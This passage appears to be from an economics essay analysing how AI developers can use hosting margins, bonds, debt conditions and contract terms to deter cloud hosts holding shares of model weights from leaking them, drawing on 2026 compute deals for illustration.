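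### Returning under a new name

All these punishments depend on a host being unable to return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study what happens when people can do so, as on many websites. Their model pairs players at random in each period. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but not who is using it.

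If names are permanent, players cooperate almost all the time, because others will cheat anyone who has just cheated. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer with no record. Players could end all cooperation after any offence, but then a single mistake would end it for everyone. A more robust solution is to let established players cheat newcomers for a while. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If 10% of the players are replaced each period, about 5% of the possible gains are lost.

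If a host can return under a new name, its only penalty for leaking is the cost of re-entry. Suppose the owners of the host in the running example close the firm after a leak, move its machines to a new company and win back the developer's business after two years. They lose two years of margins, worth $342 million today, which is too little to deter them from taking a $1 billion cut. To deter them, re-entry would have to take eight years, the same length as the suspension needed when the developer notices a leak at once.

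The developer could instead charge every new host an entry fee. If the owners could return the next year, the fee would have to be at least $1.11 billion. An honest newcomer could afford that in principle, since its margins would be worth $2.0 billion when it started. But few small hosting firms could raise $1.11 billion. Friedman and Resnick warn that a fee large enough to deter rich participants can shut out poorer ones. Requiring hosts to invest in special buildings is a weaker safeguard here, because the owners may still have the buildings when they return.

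A large cloud company can't plausibly disappear and come back under a new name, but a small firm that rents out GPUs can. The developer should therefore keep records on owners, executives and data centres as well as company names. If the developer used anonymous machines, it would need something like the identifiers that Friedman and Resnick propose. An intermediary gives each person only one such identifier in a given community, and encryption keeps even the intermediary from learning which one.

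Someone who wants the weights could also buy a host with a clean record instead of bribing it. The price would include the host's future margins, but the buyer would collect them until someone traced the leak, so the purchase could cost less than it seems. The developer can guard against this by reserving the right to end the contract and withdraw the host's access whenever the host changes owners. The developer also has to make the host's old share useless, because the new owner may already have a copy.

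## The discount rate of a hosting firm

Most of the examples so far have used a discount factor of 0.9. A developer can work out the factor for an actual host from two numbers:

δ = s/(1 + r)

The cost of capital, r, is the yearly return that the firm's lenders and shareholders require. The survival rate, s, is the chance that both the firm and its hosting business last another year. Putting these into the formula for the continuation value gives

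V = sπ/(r + 1 − s)

The denominator is the cost of capital plus the yearly chance that the business ends, so raising either by one percentage point reduces the present value of future business by about the same amount.

With a cost of capital of 8% and an annual survival rate of 0.97, the discount factor δ is 0.898. A margin of $200 million a year is then worth $1.76 billion, well above the host's $1 billion share of the proceeds from a leak. If the survival rate drops to 0.80, δ drops to 0.74 and the host has only $571 million to lose, so it leaks. The break-even survival rate is 0.90.

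A survival rate of 0.97 is a strong assumption, because it means the business lasts 33 years on average, compared with five years at 0.80. Even if the host stays solvent, the developer may fail, move the work to its own data centres or use a right to end the contract early. Some hosts have no record from which to estimate the survival rate. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy $10 billion of computing over six years from Volta, a cloud company that had just launched, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (2026).

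### What cloud companies pay to borrow

Oracle is a large cloud company with other businesses. CoreWeave is a smaller one that rents out AI chips and has borrowed heavily to buy them. The price of insuring a firm's debt against default roughly shows how likely lenders think a default is. In mid-October 2026, insuring $100 of bonds cost $2.88 a year for Oracle and more than $10 for CoreWeave, according to *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

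Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5.30% that week. Adding the insurance cost to that yield suggests that Oracle would have paid about 8.2% to borrow. CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15%, compared with an average of 8.41% for companies with low credit ratings, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Four months earlier, CoreWeave (2026) had sold unsecured dollar notes at 9.625%.

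A bond's yield already includes compensation for the risk that the borrower defaults. A developer that uses the yield as r should leave that risk out of s to avoid counting it twice. The table allows only for a 3% yearly chance that the hosting business ends while the firm survives.

| Borrower | Yearly rate | Discount factor | Largest cut that a $200 million margin outweighs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
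| Oracle, October 2026 (estimate) | 8.2% | 0.90 | $1.74 billion |
| CoreWeave, new notes, June 2026 | 9.6% | 0.88 | $1.54 billion |
| CoreWeave, traded bonds, October 2026 | 15% | 0.84 | $1.08 billion |

Oracle is close to the running example, and CoreWeave would barely pass the test. Insuring Amazon's and Alphabet's debt cost much less than insuring Oracle's, so the limit for them would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

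These limits are probably too high. The hosting margin belongs to the shareholders, who usually require a higher return than lenders do. Bondholders also tend to recover part of their money after a default, whereas shareholders may lose the whole margin, so the yield understates the shareholders' loss from default.

Default insurance allows a more direct estimate. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record $13.14 per $100 on 25 November, which Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, interprets as a 68% chance of default. If that covers five years, the usual term of such insurance, the chance is about 20% a year. With the 3% chance that the business ends for other reasons and a safe interest rate of 5.3%, the margin outweighs a cut of at most $560 million. By the common rule of thumb that lenders recover 40% of what a failed borrower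 owes, Oracle's chance of default in October was about 4.8% a year, which puts its limit at $1.43 billion.

Sellers of this insurance charge extra for bearing the risk, so the true chance of default is probably lower than the price implies. But if CoreWeave's chance of default were only 10% a year, and its cost of capital 8%, the limit would still be $843 million.

CoreWeave can borrow more cheaply against a good customer's contract. In December it completed a six-year loan of $4.35 billion at three percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元* (2026). A separate company set up for the purpose took out the loan, with the AI chips CoreWeave is installing for Meta as security. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) put the expected yield at 7% to 7.5%, about half what CoreWeave's unsecured bonds paid.

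This lower rate reflects Meta's ability to pay and the resale value of the chips, so it is weak evidence of how much CoreWeave's owners value their future margins. A developer that used it would calculate a limit of about $1.9 billion and mistakenly conclude that CoreWeave was safer than Oracle.

The 15% yield could instead overstate CoreWeave's discount rate. Its finance chief said that the company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. A firm unwilling to borrow at 15% may have a discount rate below that, although it may simply have had cheaper loans available.

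Borrowing costs also change faster than hosting contracts do. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that a data-centre company sold bonds at 7% in June 2026 to finance a site for CoreWeave, compared with 10% the previous November. By October, investors had become far more cautious, and the margin needed to deter CoreWeave from taking a $1 billion cut had risen from $130 million a year in June to $186 million. A developer that agreed in June to a margin of $150 million a year would have paid enough to keep CoreWeave honest then, but not by October.

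The developer could avoid this by paying more than it needs to in good years, or by agreeing to raise the margin when the host's credit gets worse. The second option costs less on average, but it means paying a struggling host more just as other creditors are withdrawing, and it gives the host a reason to look financially weak.

### When the owners have little left to lose

Financial distress lowers s, so the host's future margins are worth less. It also makes limited liability matter more. A company's owners can't lose more than their shares are worth, and if the company has large debts, its shares may be worth much less than its business.

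Suppose a host has future margins worth $1.8 billion and other assets worth $0.7 billion. It joins a leak for $1 billion and hides the money in its accounts. The firm is then worth $3.5 billion if nobody traces the leak, but only $1.7 billion if someone does, because the margins vanish. Lenders first take what they are owed, and the owners keep the rest.

| Debts | Owners' stake if honest | If they leak and escape | If they leak and someone traces it | Chance of tracing needed to deter them |
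| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.7 billion | 56% |
| $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing | 67% |
| $2.4 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion | Nothing | 91% |
| $2.6 billion | Nothing | $0.9 billion | Nothing | 100% |

Debts of up to $1.7 billion don't change the chance of tracing needed to deter a leak, which stays at 56% because the owners still bear the full loss. Above that, lenders bear a growing share of the loss, so a leak puts more of their money at risk and less of the owners'. The owners of the host in the last row have nothing to lose, so leaking is worthwhile for them if there is any chance of not being traced.

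Heavier fines won't deter these owners, because a firm with $2.4 billion of debts and $1.7 billion of assets can't pay its lenders in full, let alone a fine. Only money the host has set aside beforehand, such as a bond, avoids this problem.

Dina reports that CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, owed $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. In the third quarter it earned $207 million before interest, and its interest bill was $846 million. But revenue had risen 168% in a year, and customers had signed contracts for another $132.5 billion. Those contracts could be very profitable if the company survives, so its owners still have a reason to protect them.

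But much of the contract income is already promised to lenders. In *CoreWeave* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors note that each of the company's large equipment loans is secured on particular customer contracts, and lenders are paid first from the cash each deal brings in. CoreWeave expected its latest loan to cover more than 90% of the equipment's cost.

Borrowing weakens one of the safeguards that Klein and Leffler's theory suggests, in which a host spends $1.8 billion on assets useful only to one developer. If a loan covers 90% of the cost and the lenders have no claim on the rest of the firm, the owners have invested only $180 million. In a competitive market, their share of future margins would also be worth about that much. A leak that ended the business would cost the lenders up to $1.62 billion and the owners about $180 million.

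The lenders then have the stronger reason to prevent a leak, and they could require security inspections as a condition of the loan. They would be less useful after a leak, because telling the developer about it would end the payments that the host needs to repay them.

A developer should therefore ask what the host's owners would lose, not only what the firm would lose. It should subtract from π any loan payments made out of the contract's income, unless the owners would have to make those payments anyway. If $150 million of the $200 million annual margin goes to a loan that the owners would not have to repay themselves, they lose only $50 million a year by leaking. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses have a present value of $450 million.

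A hosting business can survive default. The machines may keep running while a court reorganises the firm, and the lenders may end up owning it. The future margins then go to the new owners instead of the old ones, with fewer debts to pay first. So a host may be most dangerous shortly before bankruptcy, while owners who expect to lose everything still control it.

### Hosts that get into trouble together

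Using several hosts doesn't protect the developer much against a slump in the whole industry. When insurance on CoreWeave's debt became expensive in October, the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached record highs, though most of them started from a low level.

Suppose that each host in a 2 of 3 scheme has a survival rate of 0.97 and a continuation value of $1.76 billion, and that a leak is worth $2.0 billion. If one host's survival rate drops to 0.80, it and a healthy partner still have $2.33 billion to lose between them, which is more than the leak is worth. If two hosts' survival rates drop to 0.80, they have $1.14 billion to lose between them and can both gain from a leak.

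Developers know that their suppliers depend on credit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its amended filing before going public, warned investors that some of its computing providers need outside financing, and that capacity might arrive late or not at all if that financing became unavailable. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions, such as the supplier's financing, or to rights to end the deal.

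In the same month as the sell-off, Elon Musk wrote on X that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and predicted that many small AI clouds would disappear. Musk has an interest in this, because his company SpaceX sells computing to Anthropic. Investors also placed more than $10 billion of orders for CoreWeave's December loan, so lenders were still willing to finance a smaller cloud with a strong customer. But a survival rate of 0.97 looks hard to justify for a host without a strong customer.

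### How airlines and banks behave when the future is worth less

No one has studied whether hosts near bankruptcy are more likely to leak weights. The closest evidence comes from industries where a firm can raise its income today by damaging its future business.

Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, studied American airlines. An airline can save money by employing fewer baggage handlers or leaving less slack in its timetable, but passengers who lose their bags may choose another airline next time. They compared mishandled baggage, late flights and prices with each airline's financial condition, and adjusted for the fact that poor service can also cause financial trouble.

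Service got worse when airlines were in financial distress, as the formula for V predicts, because an airline that may not survive gains less from a loyal passenger. Bankruptcy affected quality differently than distress did. That fits the idea that court-supervised reorganisation changes the owners' incentives, although the airline results can't show that the same would happen with hosts.

Banks are closer to hosts in one way, because a bank that fails loses the value of its charter, just as a host loses V when the developer drops it. The charter is the bank's licence to operate, and its value comes from the future profits that limited competition allows.

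American deposit insurance gave banks a reason to take risks. Each bank paid the same rate however risky its loans were, so shareholders kept the profits when risky loans did well, and the insurer covered depositors when the loans did badly. Yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years, and serious problems appeared only in the early 1980s. To explain the delay, Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the hypothesis that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, and that banks with less to lose then made riskier investments and kept less capital to absorb losses. He found that falling charter values went together with rising risk.

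Hosts might likewise start to act on an old temptation once a developer had bid their margins down.

Both studies offer only limited evidence about hosts. A late flight is legal and visible, and loses an airline one passenger's goodwill, while a leak is a crime that a host commits once and tries to hide. Few managers who would cut baggage staff would also sell stolen weights to a foreign government. Banks can also increase their risk gradually, whereas a host either joins a leak or doesn't.

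Keeley's banks also had insured depositors, who had little reason to charge a risky bank more. A host's lenders aren't insured, and CoreWeave's 15% yield shows that they charge more when they are worried. The theory behind Keeley's test is also simpler than the hosting game. *Closure Rules, Market Power* describes it as a one-period model in which shareholders keep the charter only if the bank stays solvent. Later researchers have not always found the same link between charter values and risk.

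The two studies therefore support the direction of the effect but not its size. A developer has good reason to worry when a host's credit gets worse, but can't use these studies to calculate the chance that the host will leak.

### Managers who care less about the future than their investors do

The formula takes r from the firm's investors, but its managers make the decisions and may be less patient. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) found that large American companies required new investments to return an average of 12.2% a year after inflation, which was more than shareholders had typically earned.

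With inflation at 3%, a 12.2% real return is about 15.6% in nominal terms. At that discount rate and a survival rate of 0.97, a fixed margin of $200 million a year is worth $1.04 billion, compared with $1.76 billion at 8%. The host in the running example would only just stay honest at the higher rate.

A firm's required return can overstate its impatience. Executives may set it high because the people who propose projects exaggerate the benefits, or because the firm has too few good managers to run every worthwhile project. Neither is a reason to put a lower value on a hosting business the firm already has.

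Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, asked more than 400 financial executives directly about this kind of choice, and 78% said they would give up some long-term value to report smoother earnings. That is better evidence of impatience, since the executives admitted to the trade-off themselves. But the survey concerned ordinary business decisions, and it doesn't show that they would give up a billion dollars of future income.

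A manager may also expect to leave before most of the future margins arrive. If the manager has a 15% chance of leaving each year and cares only about profits earned before leaving, the survival rate falls from 0.97 to 0.82. At a cost of capital of 8%, the host's future margins are then worth $645 million to the manager.

That calculation assumes that the manager benefits from the leak in the same proportion as from the margins, which is doubtful. The firm can't report the sale of stolen weights as ordinary profit, so the money may never reach the manager's bonus. Prosecutors can still charge a manager who has moved to another job. A manager who takes a bribe personally is more worrying, because they would weigh the bribe against their own career. A $20 million bribe might be enough, and the host's $200 million margin would hardly affect the decision.

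Some managers are more optimistic about their firm's future than its lenders are. Phillips and Peck report that when CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15% in a day in October, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new kind of company and that he was confident in the business. A chief executive who believes this will put s close to 1 whatever the price of default insurance, and so will see more to lose from a leak. The honesty condition depends on what the people running the host believe, rather than on the bond yields that the developer can check daily.

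## Contract length, notice periods and payment terms

In the running example, future margins are worth $1.8 billion only because the business has no end date. Real contracts have one. If a contract has τ yearly payments left after this year's, and the host expects no further business, its continuation value is

V(τ) = δπ + δ²π + … + δ^τ π = πδ(1 − δ^τ)/(1 − δ)

This is the textbook formula for the value of a fixed series of payments, applied to a hosting margin. The contract is worth the value of an endless stream of margins minus the part that would come after the contract ends, which is a fraction δ^τ of that value.

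With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a contract with five years left is worth $737 million to the host, 59% less than one that continues indefinitely. Losing $737 million is not enough to deter the host from taking $1 billion. Seven remaining years are worth $939 million and eight are worth $1,025 million, so the contract must have at least eight years left to deter the host.

| Years left after this one | Value of a $200 million margin | Smallest margin that deters a $1 billion cut |
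| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $180 million | $1,111 million |
| 3 | $488 million | $410 million |
| 5 | $737 million | $271 million |
| 8 | $1,025 million | $195 million |
| 10 | $1,172 million | $171 million |
| 20 | $1,581 million | $126 million |
| No end date | $1,800 million | $111 million |

Years 11 to 20 of a twenty-year contract add less deterrence than years 6 to 10 of a ten-year contract. At this margin, a contract of any length would fail to deter a host whose cut was more than $1.8 billion.

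These values may be slightly too low for a contract that the developer can't cancel. The discount factor of 0.9 combines 5% interest with a 5.5% yearly chance that the business ends, and such a contract reduces that chance. If the contract eliminated it, six years would be enough instead of eight.

Slow detection matters much more. The table assumes that the developer traces every leak before the next payment. If the detection rate is 0.1 a year, a host with five years left on its contract has only $182 million at risk, because the contract will probably run out before anyone traces the leak.

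### Renewal

A host that passes the test with eight years left fails it a year later. A contract with no prospect of renewal therefore only postpones the problem of the final years.

Let ρ be the chance that the developer renews each time a contract runs out, always at the same margin and for L years. In the last year of a contract, a certain renewal would be worth some amount R. The new contract brings V(L), and when it ends there is again a chance ρ of another, so R = V(L) + ρδ^L R. Solving for R and discounting it to the present gives a continuation value of

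V(τ) + ρδ^τ V(L)/(1 − ρδ^L)

With six-year contracts and an 80% chance of renewal, the host has $737 million in guaranteed margins in the first year and expects renewals worth $693 million, which together outweigh a $1 billion cut. In the last year it has no guaranteed margins left, but the renewals are closer and so worth $1,174 million. If the chance of renewal is only 50%, the total is $1,076 million in the first year but falls to $996 million in the second, which is less than the cut. The host stays honest throughout the contract only if it puts the chance of renewal at 73% or more.

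That 73% chance of renewal is the host's own estimate, and the developer can't write it into the contract. It also has to be the chance of renewal at the old margin, because the host would earn little from renewing if competing bids had driven the price down.

### What real contracts look like

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, disclosed how firmly it is committed to its cloud suppliers. The table gives the terms after the first amendment, which came a week later. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments and dates, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the contracts can be ended.

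| Supplier | Commitment | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, and it can drop capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
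| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after January or March 2027 |

The figures kept changing while Anthropic prepared to sell shares. The Google minimum had been about $114.5 billion in the original filing. A further amendment on 10 November raised Anthropic's total commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), so individual minimums may have changed again.

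The SpaceX deal has grown the most. Willison (2026) quotes a May filing in which SpaceX said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compare the two companies' filings and show that by October they had raised the payment to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and had moved the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027. The six-year, $10 billion agreement with the new cloud company Volta is small compared with any of these.

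All of these contracts buy computing capacity. They don't pay anyone to keep a share of secret-shared weights, so they are useful only for judging scale.

The next table estimates how large a leak such a contract could outweigh. The filings don't give the suppliers' margins, so the table uses 5% and 20% of revenue. As before, the margin is what the supplier earns beyond the next-best use of its machines. The estimates assume equal annual payments, a discount factor of 0.9, no renewal, and a developer that traces every leak and can stop paying immediately. Amazon's minimum averages $11.0 billion a year, with nine years left after the first, and Volta's contract averages $1.67 billion a year, with five years left.

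| Contract | Largest cut outweighed at a 5% margin | At a 20% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $3.0 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Volta | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |

Amazon would need a margin of only 1.6% for its profit to outweigh a $1 billion cut, while Volta would need 16%. At a margin of 12%, Volta would earn about $200 million a year, the figure used in the running example.

An estimate of 5% could still be far too high for some suppliers' margins. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX why it hadn't filed its Anthropic agreements, the company replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing was so scarce. Cape Fear Advisors also report that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If SpaceX was right about the market, it could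 have replaced that revenue within months, and its margin, as the term is used here, was close to zero. But the company had a legal reason to play down its dependence.

### Take-or-pay

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. Clauses like this make a host's income predictable, which seems useful to a developer trying to keep the host honest, but the income may also continue after a leak.

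If hosts publish the weights, customers can get the model elsewhere, and the developer's sales fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so a fall could come quickly. Under a contract that charges only for use, the hosts would share the loss, which helps to deter them from leaking even if nobody can identify the leaker. Under a take-or-pay contract, they still receive the minimum payment unless the developer goes bankrupt or proves that they broke the contract.

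Take-or-pay also removes the main advantage of margins over bonds, which is that the developer can act on a strong suspicion without having to prove it. A developer that owes a minimum payment has to prove its case to a court or an arbitrator before it can stop paying, and until then it can only decline to renew.

This changes which contract length works best. The next table compares three lengths, each with an overall 80% chance that the business continues past six years. The figures are for the first year of a contract, in millions of dollars. In each case, the developer discovers the leak at once and correctly suspects the host, so it won't renew, but it may not be able to prove the breach.

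| Length of each contract | Chance of each renewal | Guaranteed margins | Expected from renewals | At risk if proof is certain | At risk if the chance of proof is 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 96% | 0 | 1,305 | 1,305 | 1,305 |
| 3 years | 89% | 342 | 1,016 | 1,358 | 1,118 |
| 6 years | 80% | 737 | 693 | 1,430 | 914 |

The longest contract gives the host the most to lose when proof is certain but the least when proof is hard, and the host with a six-year contract then takes the $1 billion. The dangerous period also moves to the start of the contract. With a 30% chance of proof, that host has less than $1 billion at risk in the first two years, when renewal is still far off, and more than $1 billion in every later year.

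An unproved leak can even leave the host better off. In an earlier example, a developer pays a host $1 billion a year, and the host spends $300 million of it on power and staff. If the developer loses trust in the host and moves its work elsewhere, but still owes the full amount, the host saves the $300 million. If the host may also rent out the idle machines, it earns another $500 million net, for a total of $1.5 billion a year instead of $700 million.

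A developer can avoid most of this by using the suspected host's machines for work that involves no secret weights, such as running open models. The host then earns as much as before, so it still isn't punished. The contract could also require the host to hand over whatever it earns by renting out capacity the developer has paid for.

The developer could instead pay a fee to leave without proving anything. The fee has to be small, because it offsets the host's loss and so weakens the deterrent. The host in this example earns a 20% margin, so a fee of 20% of the remaining payments would cover its entire loss, while a fee of 10% would cover half. With a 10% fee, five years left on a six-year contract and an 80% chance of renewal, the host would stand to lose $1,062 million if the developer left on suspicion alone, which is just enough to deter it from cheating.

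Splitting the agreement into two contracts might work better. Under the first, the developer would buy computing capacity on take-or-pay terms at close to the market price, and the host could borrow against that contract. Under the second, the developer would pay a separate fee for holding a share of the weights, and could stop paying at any time. If nearly all the host's margin came from this fee, the developer could cut it off without first winning a legal case. The host would have to trust the developer not to stop the fee merely to save money, and the developer would have to earn that trust over time.

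Microsoft's contract has a milder version of the same idea. Anthropic commits to capacity in blocks and can cancel any block that Microsoft hasn't delivered. A developer could go further and make each new block conditional on still trusting the host. The host's lenders would probably object, since they would be financing buildings for orders that the developer could cancel on suspicion alone.

### The right to cure

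In all three big cloud contracts, the supplier gets a chance to remedy a breach before Anthropic can leave. This right to cure suits most problems in a data centre, because the supplier can still deliver late capacity or install a missed security update. It also protects the supplier from a customer looking for a pretext to escape an expensive contract.

A cure period, which gives the host time to remedy a breach before the contract can be terminated, is poorly suited to a leak because the host can't retrieve the leaked copies. A guilty host could still delete its own copy, dismiss an engineer, hire an auditor and claim to have remedied the breach. If the contract doesn't define a remedy, an arbitrator might agree. Meanwhile, the host continues to collect its margin and perhaps still holds a working share of the weights.

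The simplest fix is to list a leak as an incurable breach and let the developer withdraw the share immediately, while the parties argue about the money. Ordinary security lapses can keep their cure period, which gives the host a reason to report a lapse early, when the consequences of admitting it are small.

The contract must also say whether a host is responsible when a single employee steals its share. If the contract excuses such thefts, a guilty firm can blame an employee, but if it doesn't, honest hosts face a risk that they can reduce but not remove. A 2% yearly chance of losing the contract this way lowers the value of an honest host's indefinite stream of margins from $1.8 billion to $1.49 billion. Hosts should probably still be held responsible, since the remaining value exceeds the cut and the rule gives them a strong reason to watch their own staff.

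Misconduct is easier to prove if the contract says what counts as proof. The parties could name an independent investigator, require the host to keep access records, and treat missing records as a breach, so that a host could not escape liability by deleting incriminating ones. These terms don't help if the hosts copied their shares in a way that left no record of the copying.

### Short notice

By contrast, a 90-day notice clause lets the developer end the contract without proving anything, and the host's income stops within a quarter. In the running example, a guilty host would collect about $50 million during the notice period, a small addition to its $1 billion.

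But the contract guarantees only 90 days of future business, and the host is paid for those days even if it leaks. Only the business it expects after that deters it from leaking. A host with no outside interest in the matter stays honest only if it puts the chance that the developer will leave for unrelated reasons below 7.4% a year, on top of the risks already in its discount factor. If it puts that chance at 20% a year, its future margins are worth $514 million.

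The value of the business SpaceX stands to lose depends heavily on how long it expects Anthropic to stay. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion in 90 days, almost as much as Volta will receive in six years. If SpaceX were certain that Anthropic would stay for two more years after this one, its profit at a 5% margin would outweigh a cut of $3.2 billion, slightly more than nine guaranteed years of business would outweigh at Amazon. If SpaceX expected Anthropic to leave at the first opportunity, a cut of any size would be worth more than the business it stood to lose.

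Cape Fear Advisors assume that SpaceX is the supplier Anthropic would drop first. Anthropic said in its amended filing that it had bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, at a significantly higher cost than comparable capacity under multi-year commitments, and that it planned to replace short-term capacity as its long-term supply arrived. This gives a supplier little reason to count on Anthropic's business in 2028.

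Either side can end the SpaceX agreements, and Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that if data-centre capacity became scarcer, SpaceX could end the agreement and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Musk replied that SpaceX also bears a risk, because it would earn less if computing became cheap, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

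A mutual exit therefore pulls the price towards the market price, whichever way the market moves. This weakens the host's incentive to be honest, because a host paid the market price loses nothing by moving to another customer. Palihapitiya's scenario would be an exception if Anthropic had to pay more than anyone else would, because SpaceX would then have a large margin to lose. But a developer with so few alternatives couldn't credibly threaten to leave, so SpaceX might not expect to lose that margin.

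Anthropic has some ability to switch compute providers. It spent years building software that routes its work among several kinds of chip and several clouds (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer with secret-shared weights would need something similar, because its threat to drop a host is credible only if it can run the model without that host.

The host's right to leave is also a danger, because a host that has found a better customer no longer cares about keeping this one and can leak the weights on its way out. If the chance of a better offer is 10% a year, the host's future margins in the running example fall to $853 million, which no longer outweighs the cut. The developer would do better with terms that let it leave quickly but require the host to give long notice and to surrender its share of the weights as soon as it gives notice.

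Few hosts would accept that when capacity is scarce. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. If Google accepts such terms, a smaller developer may find it hard to ask for better ones.

### When the money arrives

Two contracts with the same length and total value can differ greatly in how strongly they deter cheating, depending on when the host earns its margin. This result does not appear in any source on hosting, but it follows from the formula for V(τ) if the margin can vary from year to year.

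At a discount factor of 0.9, a six-year contract with a level margin of $200 million a year is worth $937 million on the day the first payment arrives. The developer could offer the same value by paying a margin of $346 million a year in the first three years only, or $474 million a year in the last three only. In the years without a margin, the developer would still cover the host's costs. The table shows what the host has left to lose after each year's payment, in millions of dollars, if the contract is not renewed.

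| Year of the contract | Level | Front-loaded | Back-loaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 737 | 591 | 937 |
| 2 | 619 | 311 | 1,041 |
| 3 | 488 | 0 | 1,157 |
| 4 | 342 | 0 | 811 |
| 5 | 180 | 0 | 427 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Back-loading gives the host more to lose in every year but the last. On its own, it deters a $1 billion cut only in the second and third years. With an 80% chance of renewal on the same terms, the level and back-loaded contracts deter it in every year, but the front-loaded one fails in the third and fourth years, when the host has already collected its margin and the next contract is still some way off.

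Delaying payments can't do much more to deter a new host, because the host can't have more to lose than the whole contract is worth, which is $937 million here. To deter a new host from taking a $1 billion cut in the first year without relying on renewal, the developer must offer a contract worth at least $1 billion. The developer would have to pay the equivalent of $213 million a year if it defers the first year's margin, compared with $271 million a year if it pays evenly.

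New hosts need cash to build, so a developer might pay in advance for special rooms or machines. This undoes the arrangement that Klein and Leffler describe, in which a firm puts its own money into assets that it will lose if it cheats. A right to reclaim the advance after a leak would restore some of the deterrent, but the developer would have to prove the leak, and the host would have to still have the money.

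If the developer holds back the margin instead, it already has the money, so a host that wants to contest its decision to keep the margin must sue, and would have to open its records to do so. Zinner reports that Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic, and can choose to collect them by paying Anthropic less under their other agreements. A developer could similarly reserve the right to deduct its losses from a host's deferred margin.

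A drawback of back-loading is that the host has to trust the developer. By the third year of the contract, the developer owes margins worth $1.16 billion and has paid none of them, so it would profit greatly from falsely accusing the host of a leak. An honest host could also go unpaid if the developer went bankrupt because, as Zinner notes of Anthropic's minimums, a right to payment doesn't guarantee that the money will be there. An independent escrow agent could hold the deferred margins and pay them to a charity rather than the developer if the host leaked the weights, so that the developer would gain nothing by lying.

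Deferring payment also costs the developer more when the host is less patient than the developer. At a discount rate of 11.1% a year, the host values the level, front-loaded and back-loaded contracts equally. If the developer discounts at 5%, the level contract costs it $1,066 million in present value, the front-loaded one $989 million and the back-loaded one $1,172 million. The gap would be wider for a host that borrows at 15%, and a host with heavy debts might not survive three years without a margin.

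Large computing contracts tend to be back-loaded because suppliers build the capacity gradually. Cape Fear Advisors' summary of Anthropic's longer-term commitments shows $29.2 billion due in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. If Amazon's $110 billion arrived in payments that grew by 20% a year, with a 20% margin, the largest cut it could outweigh would fall only from $11.4 billion in the first year to $11.1 billion in the fifth. With level payments, it would fall from $12.1 billion to $8.1 billion over the same period.

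## Defection as the contract ends

However the developer spreads its payments, a host that has received the last one has no margin left to lose. Only a bond or the hope of another contract can still deter it. If B is the bond, V_R is what a renewed contract would be worth to the host, and ρ is the chance of getting one, the host stays honest at the end only if

B + ρV_R ≥ g

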